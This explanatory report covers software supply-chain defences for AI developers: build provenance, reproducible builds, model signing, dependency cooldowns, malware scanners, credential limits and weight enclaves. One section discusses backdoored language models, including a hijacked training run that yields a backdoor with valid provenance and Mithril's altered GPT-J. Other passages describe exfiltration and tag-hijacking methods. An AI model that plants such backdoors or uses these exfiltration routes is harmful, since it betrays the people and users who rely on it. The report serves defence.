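To reach SLSA level 3 on GitHub, developers must call a shared workflow that somebody else maintains instead of writing their own. According to SLSA, "the trust root moves rather than disappears". The owner of a popular workflow would become another supplier shared by many projects. GitHub has since closed the TanStack attacker's direct route into the cache, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*.

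Both workflow runs that published malicious packages had failed, which was visible at the time. According to SLSA, an alert for any package published during a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes. The usual tools for verifying provenance don't check whether the run succeeded.

The flaw Bloom discovered in npm's trusted publishing could also have produced misleading provenance. Help Net Security reports that an attacker who registered a maintainer's abandoned repository name could publish a package with a valid attestation naming that repository. A customer who recognised the old name would have seen nothing wrong. Under the October fix, an unused configuration expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release links the package to the repository's permanent identity.

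### Rebuilding the package to find tampering

Provenance from a hijacked build system is unreliable, but an independent party can check the package by rebuilding it elsewhere. This works if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The rebuilder compares the hash of the new file with that of the published one. A match proves that the published file is what the source code and tools produce, provided that the same attacker has not corrupted both build systems and that the rebuilder started from the right source.

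Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. A compiler may record the time or the name of the folder it ran in, or a packaging tool may add files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have to remove these differences before a mismatch is useful as a warning.

The share of software that can be built reproducibly depends on where it comes from. Debian's tests have for several years reproduced well over 90 per cent of its packages, but most of these tests compare two new builds. Matching the file that users download is harder. In a 2025 study, Julien Malka and colleagues rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from old versions of Nixpkgs, a large Linux software collection. Between 69 and 91 per cent were identical to the originals, and the rate generally rose over time. In another 2025 study, Giacomo Benedetti and colleagues sampled 4,000 packages from each of six programming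 ecosystems. The reproducible share ranged from almost none in some ecosystems to every package in others. They found that fairly simple changes to the build tools could fix most of the failures.

Google's OSS Rebuild project, launched in 2025, rebuilds popular packages from PyPI, npm and the Rust registry and publishes the results. SLSA recommends such independent rebuilders because an attack on the original pipeline's cache cannot reach their machines. A clean rebuild of TanStack's source would have differed from the malicious packages, and the same should be true of LiteLLM's October release, whose official source code was clean. Neither comparison would have protected a developer who installed the package before the rebuild finished, so installation would have to wait for a matching rebuild.

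SolarWinds is the clearest case for rebuilding software and comparing the result with the release, because the attackers corrupted only the company's build server and its repository was clean. Outsiders could not have made this check, since Orion's source code was private. SolarWinds later began to build its software in parallel in separate environments and compare the results. XZ is a harder case, because rebuilding from the malicious release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly and given false reassurance. Only a rebuild from the public repository would have revealed a difference.

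### Checking the compiler itself

Rebuilding also fails if everyone uses the same corrupt compiler, as in Thompson's example, since they will all get the same backdoored file. David A. Wheeler described a solution called diverse double-compiling in 2005. It requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second, unrelated compiler. A tester proceeds as follows:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the unrelated compiler. The resulting file will look different from the suspect one, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave as the source specifies.
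2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Have the suspect compiler compile the source too, and compare its output with the output of step 2.

If the suspect compiler is clean, the programs used in steps 2 and 3 follow the same instructions, so their outputs should be identical. If it contains Thompson's backdoor, its output will also contain the backdoor, while the other program's output will not.

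The unrelated compiler can have backdoors, as long as none of them recognises this particular source code and inserts the same malicious changes. The method also requires reproducible builds, and it cannot detect a backdoor that is visible in the source. Wheeler demonstrated it on GCC, a widely used free compiler, with Intel's compiler as the unrelated one. Outsiders cannot apply it when the source is secret, as with parts of Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

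### Why the same test fails for trained models

A developer can use a hash to check that a model file is the same one the publisher uploaded. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the hash cannot establish how the publisher made the model, because nobody can repeat the training and get the same file.

Much of the variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics chips perform many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, and the tiny differences compound over millions of training steps. Changing the driver or the software environment can also alter the results.

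Cesarano and Monperrus consider an attacker who takes over a company's training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The cluster would still issue valid provenance. A suspicious customer with enough money could repeat the training on clean machines and would get a file with a different hash. But the hashes would also differ for a model without a backdoor, so the mismatch would not prove tampering. They conclude that SLSA and in-toto do not solve this problem, because customers still have to trust whoever signs the provenance.

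Training can in principle be repeated exactly, so calling it "inherently non-reproducible" is too strong. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh trained small models, including a version of GPT-2, and reproduced the results exactly on different types of graphics chip by computing at higher precision than necessary and recording how the original run had rounded certain numbers. Their largest model had about 117 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model, and the extra precision and record-keeping make training more expensive. Few customers could afford to repeat the training of a model that cost many millions of dollars, even if the repetition were exact.

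Cesarano and Monperrus think the most practical approach is to shrink the part of model production that nobody can verify. Besides training, producing a model involves steps such as preparing the dataset, converting the weights to another file format, and reducing their precision so that the model runs faster. These steps can be deterministic, so an independent party can repeat them and compare hashes. Only training would then need other evidence that the company followed an agreed procedure. Comparing hashes would expose an attacker who altered the weights during conversion, but detecting an attacker inside the training run would depend on the quality of that other evidence.

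Another approach is to accept small differences and measure how much untampered training runs usually vary. A verifier could then repeat the training and check whether the model falls within the normal range. As with exact repetition, this is expensive. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase might also change the weights and test results so little that the model would still fall within that range.

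### Model signing and hardware attestation

Signing models is already practical. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes, and signs the list with Sigstore or an ordinary key. A customer can then detect a changed settings file as well as changed weights. Nvidia began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025. There appears to be no recent count of signed models on the public hubs, but OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has said that most models are distributed without signatures (SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown*).

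The same article describes an experiment by Mithril Security, which edited the open model GPT-J to give false answers to certain questions. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name one letter different from that of EleutherAI, the model's developer. The altered model still passed standard benchmarks. Anyone who required a signature from EleutherAI would have rejected the copy, but that check would not have detected a backdoor added during EleutherAI's own training.

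Hardware attestation could provide some evidence about the training itself. Some processors, including Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100, can run programs in a protected mode and sign a report of the software they loaded, using a key installed by the manufacturer. A customer could compare that report with the approved training program. If the program also recorded the hash of its dataset, the report could link a model to particular code and data, but it would not show that the data was free of poisoned documents.

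The customer also has to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. They could use the stolen keys to forge attestation reports, and they also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's chips. The attacker has to attach a device to the server's memory, which an insider at a data centre could do but most criminals on the internet could not. Cesarano and Monperrus call hardware attestation promising but say it does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

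## Controlling what gets installed: pinning, waiting periods and scanning

Provenance checks work only if suppliers and build services produce reliable evidence. But developers can decide on their own which versions their machines accept, how old a release must be, and whether it may run code during installation.

### Lockfiles and exact commits

A lockfile pins every package a project uses, including transitive dependencies, and usually records a hash of each file. Installing strictly from a lockfile keeps out malicious releases that appear later. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026), a security consultant's guide, recommends npm's "npm ci" command because it refuses to rewrite the lockfile when the project's requirements no longer match it. Python's pip can also write lockfiles, with an experimental command introduced in version 25.1. Willison's lockfile for two tools and their dependencies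 was 519 lines long.

Pinning only direct dependencies can increase a project's exposure to malicious updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated npm installations at past dates and found this effect in projects with many dependencies. It attributes the effect to how npm chooses versions. A complete lockfile avoids this problem for the project that uses it, because it also pins the transitive dependencies.

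Lockfiles do not cover software that people install outside the project. McMahon, who exposed the March attack on LiteLLM, had received the package through a plug-in for his code editor. Skills for AI agents create a similar gap. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a script listed a dependency without specifying a version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious version did not exist yet. An attacker could publish it later, and the script would fetch it on its next run. Pinning the dependency would have prevented this with almost no effort.

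For GitHub Actions, developers should pin an exact commit instead of a movable tag. On 24 June 2026, according to Schneider, an attacker moved 23 version tags of codfish/semantic-release-action, which automates software releases, to one malicious commit. Any workflow that named the action by one of those tags ran the attacker's code the next time it started, while workflows pinned to an earlier commit did not. Developers should likewise pin container images by hash. A LiteLLM customer who had done so in October would not have received malware through the "main-stable" tag.

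Automatic updates can undo this protection. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, and its competitor Renovate look up a tag's current commit when they update a pin. If an attacker has just moved the tag, the tool proposes the malicious commit as a routine update. Schneider recommends checking that the commit belongs to a genuine tag or branch, but the malicious commit may pass this check until the project restores its tags, because the moved tag points to it.

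### Blocking code that runs at installation

Most npm malware relies on scripts that run at installation, which few legitimate packages use. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,420 malicious package versions for *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* and found that 81.6 per cent declared such a script. They cite earlier research that found these scripts in only 2.2 per cent of npm packages. Developers can therefore stop much malware with little inconvenience by turning the scripts off except for the few packages that need them. The installer pnpm has done this by default since version 10.

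The 81.6 per cent may overstate the protection against attacks on popular packages, because the collection includes many crude look-alikes that reuse the same code. Blocking scripts would have stopped the original Shai-Hulud worm from starting. It would not have stopped the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7, which ran when a program loaded the gateway code, or in the Mistral package, which ran when a program imported the package.

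*An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that most attacks on PyPI also run at installation, but others run only when a program imports or uses the package. Python developers can avoid installation attacks by telling pip to accept only ready-built packages. These packages can still include malicious .pth files, which run the next time Python starts.

### Private mirrors and component inventories

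A company can keep its own copy of the packages it has approved and block direct downloads from public registries. This gives it one place to enforce a lockfile policy, a waiting period or a scan, and protects developers who haven't configured anything on their laptops.

But a mirror can keep serving malware after the registry has removed it. *IntelliRadar* (2024) found more than 1,000 malicious packages on PyPI mirrors, which receive no formal notice when PyPI deletes a package. For their collection, Guo and colleagues recovered 4,547 malicious npm versions from mirrors after npm had stopped serving them. A company that runs a mirror should regularly check its contents against published advisories.

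A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of a program's components and their versions in a machine-readable format, most often SPDX or CycloneDX. It helps a company find affected machines after a compromise, but it can't block an installation. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI systems and datasets in 2024. With these, a company can record which checkpoint it started from and which data it used. If the checkpoint's publisher described the training data wrongly, the inventory will repeat the error.

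Inventories of finished products also omit tools used in the pipelines that build them, such as Trivy in LiteLLM's. Periodic inventories can miss short-lived releases too. LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI for less than two hours, so a pipeline could have installed it in the morning, moved to a clean version that evening, and shown nothing unusual in a weekly inventory. Investigators would need a record of every installation to find that pipeline.

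### Waiting before installing a new version

Developers eventually have to update the versions they have pinned. A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the installer refuse any version younger than a set number of days, in the hope that someone will discover and remove a malicious release first. If the wait is longer than the exposure window, the share of installs that take the malicious version falls to zero in the reach formula.

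The security engineer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025 using ten past attacks. Eight had exposure windows of less than a week (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*). Woodruff calculated that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one (quoted in insanitybit, 2025). Ten is a small sample, but many later attacks have had even shorter exposure windows. The table adds two cases from Schneider, involving the software-building tool Nx and its extension for the code editor VS Code, and one from *CHASE* (2026), involving a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials.

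| Attack | Time until removal or discovery | Would one day have been enough? | Would seven days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console extension, May 2026 | 18 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Under 2 hours | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 2.5 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | 4–5 hours | Yes | Yes |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | No | Yes |
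| XZ Utils, 2024 | About 5 weeks | No | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | More than 8 months | No | No |
| Amazon credential stealer on PyPI, 2021–2024 | More than 3.5 years | No | No |

For the short attacks, the first day of waiting provides all the benefit. Datadog Security Labs reached the same conclusion about Axios, though it prefers a week. The extra days protect against attacks that take longer to discover, such as torchtriton. The table overstates the benefit of cooldowns because it can include only attacks that somebody has found.

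A seven-day wait would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, because the first malicious version would have become eligible for installation four weeks before Freund found it. The fixed 21-day delay that the security company Snyk applies to its automatic updates would also have expired before then. To avoid the SolarWinds compromise, customers would have had to delay a routine update for most of a year. Much longer delays can work, but few AI developers would accept such old software. Debian's stable edition, for example, receives new versions only through a separate release process, and the XZ backdoor had not reached it when Freund found it.

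A waiting period also fails if the attacker moves existing tags instead of publishing a new version, as the codfish and Trivy attackers did. Nesbitt points out a related weakness in Dependabot's cooldown for GitHub Actions, which measures age from the date of a tag's commit. A tag released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown if it is based on a 100-day-old commit.

### Which tools support waiting periods

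By late 2026 the main JavaScript and Python installers all supported cooldowns. Nesbitt dates support in pnpm and Yarn to September 2025, in Bun to October and in npm to February 2026. For Python, uv has accepted a wait in days or weeks since December 2025. pip at first accepted only a fixed cut-off date, in January 2026, and added relative waits in version 26.1. Poetry supports them from version 2.4.0. Ruby's Bundler added a cooldown in June 2026, and Elixir's Hex has one too. Rust's Cargo offers one only in its experimental builds. Developers of the package managers for Go, PHP, .NET and Dart were still discussing the idea, and Nesbitt found no discussion for Java's Maven and Gradle or for Swift.

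Most of these tools have no waiting period unless the user sets one. pnpm has waited one day by default since version 11, and Dependabot now waits three. VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours, but exempts publishers that Microsoft trusts, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. Schneider objects that these publishers are attractive targets, and attackers published malicious versions of an official Microsoft Python package in May.

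Few projects had chosen to use a cooldown before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By 30 April 2026, 135 of them (9 per cent) had set a cooldown, usually of seven days. None of these projects had abandoned it completely, which suggests that the inconvenience is tolerable.

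A cooldown can also fail silently. Tanaka and colleagues found one project that had misnamed the setting, so its four-day cooldown delayed nothing. Schneider warns that pip's option may have no effect behind a mirror that does not report upload times. Developers can test the setting by trying to install a package version released that morning.

### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

insanitybit objects that Woodruff's figures come from a world in which most people did not wait. If everyone waited a week, victims might simply discover the malware a week later. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, adds that people who wait benefit from those who don't, and who test new releases for them without having agreed to it.

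Much of the detection, however, doesn't depend on anyone installing the release, because automated scanners download new releases and analyze the code. The security company Socket flagged the malicious Axios release about six minutes after publication, according to Heffner. Security companies were as fast with LiteLLM in October, and researchers detected the Tensorlake release in 11 minutes.

This answers only part of the objection. McMahon found the March LiteLLM malware because it crashed his computer, and Freund found the XZ backdoor while running it. If everyone had waited, discoveries like these would have come later. Attackers could also write malware that is harder for scanners to recognise, since they would no longer gain from the first few hours.

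Paterson proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. During the wait, scanners could inspect the release and maintainers could notice if they had not authorised it. The queue would protect everyone, including people who don't know about cooldowns, and make a stolen publishing credential much less useful. But urgent fixes would need a faster route, which an attacker with a stolen credential would try to use.

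### How well scanners detect malicious packages

Detection used to be far slower. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages had been available for an average of 209 days, with a median of 67, before anyone reported them publicly. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) found that in August 2019 none of the three registries it examined claimed to scan packages automatically or review them by hand. npm and PyPI now run automated scans, but they do not hold every release until it passes. The security company StepSecurity, cited by Heffner, says most malicious releases are discovered within 24 hours. Comparing that figure with the older ones exaggerates the improvement, because malware in a popular package attracts attention that an obscure look-alike may never get.

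Guo and colleagues tested 11 npm scanners on the 6,420 malicious versions and on 7,288 popular, harmless packages. The table shows four of the results. The false-alarm figures for GuardDog and SocketAI are calculated from the published rates.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious versions caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 86% |
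| GuardDog | Follows data from private sources to the network | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SocketAI | Asks a language model to judge the code | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | Gives a language model similar known malware for comparison | 93.8% | 1.5% |

Legitimate programs and malware use the same functions, so a scanner has to infer what a package is for. Packj catches nearly all malware but would be useless for automatic blocking because it also flags too many legitimate packages. AI gateways may be especially hard to tell from malware. LiteLLM, for example, normally reads API keys and sends them over the internet, as credential-stealing malware does.

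SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference of 49 percentage points comes from how each scanner used it. SocketAI, which Guo and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, told the model to question its own findings of malware, and the model often reversed correct answers. SocketAI also skipped files in large packages. IntelGuard instead gave the model examples retrieved from a collection based on more than 8,000 threat reports. Some of those reports may have covered malware in the test, in which case IntelGuard would do worse against a new attack than its result suggests. But GPT-4.1 mini was a small model from 2025, and a current one might do better with either method.

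AI-based scanning therefore offers a modest gain over the best conventional tool in this test, but it can take far longer. SocketAI took 146 seconds per package, while GuardDog took 2.55. A sensible arrangement would run a fast scanner on every package and a language model only on the suspicious ones, though any malicious package the fast scanner missed would never reach the language model.

Scanners trained on old malware also become less accurate. One machine-learning tool detected 87 per cent of malware from 2021 but only 39 per cent of malware from 2023, because attackers' code had become shorter and simpler and so looked more like ordinary packages. Four-fifths of the malware in the study used no evasion techniques, and scanners' results could worsen if that changed.

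Even a correct warning protects only people who act on it. In October, PyPI quarantined LiteLLM more than an hour and a half after the first scanners spotted the malware. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that companies should inspect each release as they download it and quarantine the suspicious ones instead of delaying every release. Sonatype sells a product that does this, but accepts that a short wait can be a reasonable additional layer. The error rates above support using both, since even IntelGuard missed one malicious version in sixteen.

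### Urgent fixes and the April 2026 LiteLLM flaw

A cooldown also delays fixes for known flaws, leaving customers vulnerable while they wait. In April 2026 LiteLLM fixed a serious flaw in its gateway. The gateway inserted the key from an incoming request directly into a database command before checking that the key was valid. Anyone who could reach the gateway could therefore add instructions to that command and read the database without logging in. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.83.0, the first release from the pipeline LiteLLM rebuilt after the March attack.

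Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports what the security company Sysdig observed:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | LiteLLM releases the fix, version 1.83.7 |
| 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes an advisory in its own repository |
| 24 April, 16:17 | The advisory appears in GitHub's global database, which feeds Dependabot and other tools |
| 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig sees the first attack |

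The release date comes from The Hacker News (2026), whose account puts the attack later on 26 April. Sysdig's report gives 36 hours and seven minutes between the global listing and the first attempt. The attacker went straight to the tables that hold customers' virtual keys, provider credentials and gateway settings. Sysdig did not confirm a successful theft and saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen key.

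Most defenders had 36 hours of warning, but the attacker may have had longer, because LiteLLM's own advisory had been public for more than five days. Sysdig is still worried about how quickly attackers now exploit flaws. Clark told SC Media that they took an average of 23 days in 2025 and now take hours. If attackers still took 23 days, waiting a week to install an update would rarely matter.

In this case, a seven-day wait would have blocked the fix until 26 April, the day of the attack. A three-day wait would have allowed it on 22 April, before the global database listed the flaw. A shorter wait gives developers less protection against malware that takes days to discover, but it lets them install fixes sooner, even if nobody has marked those fixes as urgent.

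Several tools already make exceptions. Dependabot lets security updates skip the wait. According to Nesbitt, Hex lifts it for any package whose installed version has an advisory against it. That is convenient but slightly too generous, because an attacker who takes over the package at that moment can publish a malicious version that also skips the wait. A narrower rule would be:

1. Refuse any version less than seven days old.
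2. If a published advisory covers the installed version, allow the exact version that the advisory names as the fix, whatever its age.
3. Before installing that version, scan it and have someone review what changed.

A LiteLLM customer who followed this rule could have installed 1.83.7 as soon as the global database listed the flaw, 36 hours before the attack. The release was about five days old by then, so the exception would have shortened the wait by only two days. The rule would still have blocked the malicious March and October versions unless an advisory had named one of them as a fix.

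The review in the third step has to be quick. Schneider suggests, as an example, assessing critical flaws within 24 hours and fixing them within 72. A company that took the full 72 hours from the global listing would have been a day and a half late. If it could not update in time, it could have followed Sysdig's advice to take the gateway off the public internet without installing anything new.

Someone who controls a project's GitHub account could publish a false advisory that lists a malicious version as the fix. Waiting for the advisory to appear in the global database gives an outsider a chance to question it, but in April one took nearly four days to appear there. Customers of software as exposed as an AI gateway may do better to follow the project's own advisories and check the listed version themselves.

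## Limiting the damage: credentials, isolation and recovery

Some malware will get past waiting periods and scanners, and what it can do depends on the machine it runs on. A security team can prepare by choosing a machine, assuming that one of its packages is malicious, and listing every credential, file and network that the package could reach. The list may include dozens of accounts for a developer's laptop, but it can be almost empty for a machine that only runs tests. Shortening the list helps even against malware that no scanner recognises.

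### Credentials that expire soon and permit little

Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential can be used. TeamPCP used LiteLLM's publishing token five days after releasing its malicious copy of Trivy. If the token leaked that way, it would have expired by then with a one-hour lifetime. The master key that LiteLLM failed to revoke still worked 136 days after it leaked, and a 30-day expiry would have disabled it. Short lifetimes don't help when malware uses a credential immediately, as in the TanStack attack.

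Limiting what a credential permits can help even then. GitHub lets an administrator restrict a token to named repositories and withhold permission to edit workflow files. If LiteLLM had restricted the owner's token on its Agent Platform in both ways, the attacker could not have used it to add the workflows that captured two engineers' tokens on 10 October.

People's accounts need limits too. During the March attack, someone used a maintainer's compromised account to expose 70 of LiteLLM's private repositories within minutes, according to BoostSecurity Labs. An engineer who rarely changes repository settings could do so from a separate administrator account that she keeps off her everyday laptop.

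In the spread formula, keeping fewer long-lived credentials on each machine reduces *a*, the number that malware steals from it, and narrowing each credential's permissions reduces *b*, the number of packages it can publish. But narrow permissions are tedious to maintain. When an agent or pipeline fails because it lacks a permission, the quickest fix is to grant it far more access than it needs.

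### Approval by two people with physical keys

The attacker released LiteLLM's October malware using two engineers' tokens, which were strings of text that worked from any computer. A physical security key is much harder to steal remotely because its secret never leaves the device, and it can require someone to touch it before it signs an approval. If LiteLLM had required a touch on two such keys, the stolen tokens would not have been enough to approve the release. The attacker might still have switched the rule off, as with branch protection, unless LiteLLM enforced it in a system that the owner's GitHub token could not change.

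Anthropic uses a similar rule for access to its model weights. According to its May 2025 account of its security measures, an employee who needs access must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The permission then expires automatically.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to defend AI developers against the most capable states, suggests using cryptography to enforce joint approval. Two people would each hold part of a secret, and neither part would work alone.

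Two honest people can still approve a malicious release. A TanStack maintainer triggered a malicious release by accepting a harmless fix, and a second reviewer would have found nothing wrong with that fix.

### Separate machines for testing, building and publishing

Testing a program requires running a lot of other people's code, but uploading the finished file requires running very little of it. The security scanner that apparently leaked LiteLLM's token in March didn't need to run in the same environment as the token.

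Any code that runs in a job with permission to request a publishing credential can publish, as Appwrite points out about TanStack. If TanStack had given that permission only to a separate job that uploaded finished packages, the malware would have found no publishing token in the test machine's memory. But the malware could still have altered the packages before the upload, so the build needs protection too.

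According to Snyk, the malicious files entered TanStack's release job through a shared cache, which GitHub's tool could write to with its own internal credential. Running the release job on a fresh machine and ignoring caches from other jobs would have stopped the attack before any malicious file reached the job. Releases would take longer because the job would have to download and build everything again.

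Fresh machines also make it harder for an intruder to stay. At SolarWinds, the attackers' tool ran on the build server and monitored it for Orion builds. If the company had deleted the server after each build, the attackers would have had to reinstall the tool each time or corrupt the template for new servers.

### Restricting outgoing traffic

Malware that steals credentials usually has to send them somewhere. A build machine needs to contact only a few services, such as a package registry and a code host, so a company can block everything else. This would have stopped Codecov's altered script from sending secrets to the attacker's server, and the March LiteLLM malware from reaching its look-alike web address. In October, it could also have stopped the attacker's workflows from sending the two engineers' tokens to a public website for collecting web requests. But the attacker had an owner's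 powers on GitHub, so LiteLLM would have had to enforce the restriction outside it.

Blocking known bad addresses is a weaker defense than allowing only approved ones. The security company Hunt.io told The Hacker News (2026) that two of TeamPCP's server addresses were already active in November 2025, about six months before the TanStack attack. A filter that blocked only new addresses would have let the traffic through.

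TeamPCP also prepared for blocked connections. The malware in Mistral's Python package had three ways to send out what it stole:

1. It tried a fixed server.
2. If that failed, it searched public messages on GitHub for a replacement address signed by the attackers.
3. As a last resort, it uploaded the data to the victim's own GitHub repository.

Nearly all build machines need access to GitHub, so a list of permitted addresses would probably have allowed the third method. To block it, the company also has to control what the machine can do on GitHub, for example by giving it a token that can read code but not upload anything.

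Laptops are harder to restrict, because developers visit too many websites to list in advance. Anthropic limits which programs can run on its employees' devices. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Tensorlake malware's main program ran on a JavaScript tool called Bun. A limit like Anthropic's could have stopped that program on any laptop where the company had not approved Bun. It would do less against malicious code that runs in Python, which most AI developers have to allow.

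### Keeping model weights apart

An ordinary developer's laptop is a bad place for valuable weights because any package the developer installs may be able to read them. Yet in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the group behind the SL5 draft said that researchers at AI companies still sometimes kept weights on their laptops.

Thiergart and colleagues propose storing the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", groups of machines in a single building, inside a larger network with no internet connection. Only code that the company has tested and signed may run there, and nobody may write code interactively, so a researcher couldn't run "pip install". Malware could still get in if it passed the tests, because the signature would show only that the company had approved the code.

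The remaining protection is a limit on how fast data can leave. Model weights are much larger than the text a model produces, so a low limit can delay a thief without blocking normal work. If the hardware lets out 1 megabyte per second, for example, copying 1 terabyte of weights would take about 11.6 days.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
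| The same weights, shrunk to a quarter of the size | 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days |
| A large collection of source code | 5 gigabytes | 83 minutes |
| A long document on training methods | 300 kilobytes | 0.3 seconds |
| An API key | 100 bytes | 0.0001 seconds |

The second row applies if a thief stores each weight less precisely, which lowers the model's quality somewhat. The limit must also cover the enclave as a whole. If ten machines could each send 1 megabyte per second, together they could send out the full terabyte in 28 hours.

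Even a strict limit only slows a theft, giving someone more time to notice it. The intruder at Mercor had access for up to six days, long enough to copy about half a terabyte at this speed, and the SolarWinds attackers would have had months. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025 and combines them with systems that can block suspicious traffic. It called the limits preliminary and said it expected eventually to set them low enough to make stealing weights undetected very difficult.

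A low limit on outbound data may be impractical for a company with many customers. At roughly four bytes per token, a limit of 1 megabyte per second allows about 250,000 tokens each second. Ten thousand simultaneous users receiving 50 tokens a second each would need twice that. Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on models a company uses internally for research, and suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave.

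The table also shows what the limit cannot protect. In May 2026, according to The Hacker News, TeamPCP offered for sale about 5 gigabytes of what it said was Mistral's internal source code, at a price of $25,000. At 1 megabyte per second, an attacker could copy out that much code in under an hour and a half.

Training methods are harder still to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can reveal some of them in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. The report identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge. A company can reduce the number of people and suppliers who have it, but can't confine all of it to one building.

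### RAND's security levels and the draft for level 5

RAND had earlier proposed a scale for protecting weights, which many in the field still use. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand:

| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
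| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those agencies in their highest-priority operations |

TeamPCP's attacks probably belong at level 3, and the SolarWinds operation at level 4 or above. Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the study, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the study identified 38 distinct attack methods. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, lists three that involve suppliers: the services and equipment a company uses, the code it builds into its own, and vendors with access to its information. Orion, LiteLLM and Mercor are examples of the three, in that order.

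The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse the text.

Under the draft's supplier rules, which go well beyond scanning packages, a company would keep an inventory of its suppliers, apply its security requirements to their subcontractors, and X-ray critical hardware. Connections between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so compromising one manufacturer would not be enough to expose the traffic. Training data from outside would stay in a separate area until it passed screening, but according to the draft, existing methods cannot reliably detect a sophisticated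 attack hidden in data.

It also asks companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. This could reveal a security feature that never works, but it would probably miss tampering that affected only a few chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 had been altered, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 10 per cent of the time.

### What leading laboratories say, and who has checked

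Anthropic's May 2025 account lists supply-chain attacks among the six main ways attackers could reach its model weights, and mentions compromised libraries, development tools and cloud providers. The company says it scans dependencies, verifies packages, and uses the SLSA framework for its build pipeline. Partners that host its models must have equivalent protections, including access controls and penetration tests.

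The standard Anthropic was meeting, ASL-3, covers attacks by criminal groups such as TeamPCP and untargeted state attacks. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, so it would not cover an operation like SolarWinds if the attackers singled out Anthropic from among their victims.

Anthropic has since become more cautious about promising stronger protection on its own. GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the company's February 2026 safety policy now treats RAND's level 4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, but that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. The new policy requires a published roadmap of security goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

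OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists software supply-chain compromise among the incidents that show threats are growing. In August, OpenAI tightened its own security because its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE reports that the company restricted the model's network access and emphasized encrypting its weights. OpenAI said many of Astra's workloads would remain paused until it had moved them to environments that met the stricter requirements. Restricting network access should also limit what a malicious package could do in the same environment.

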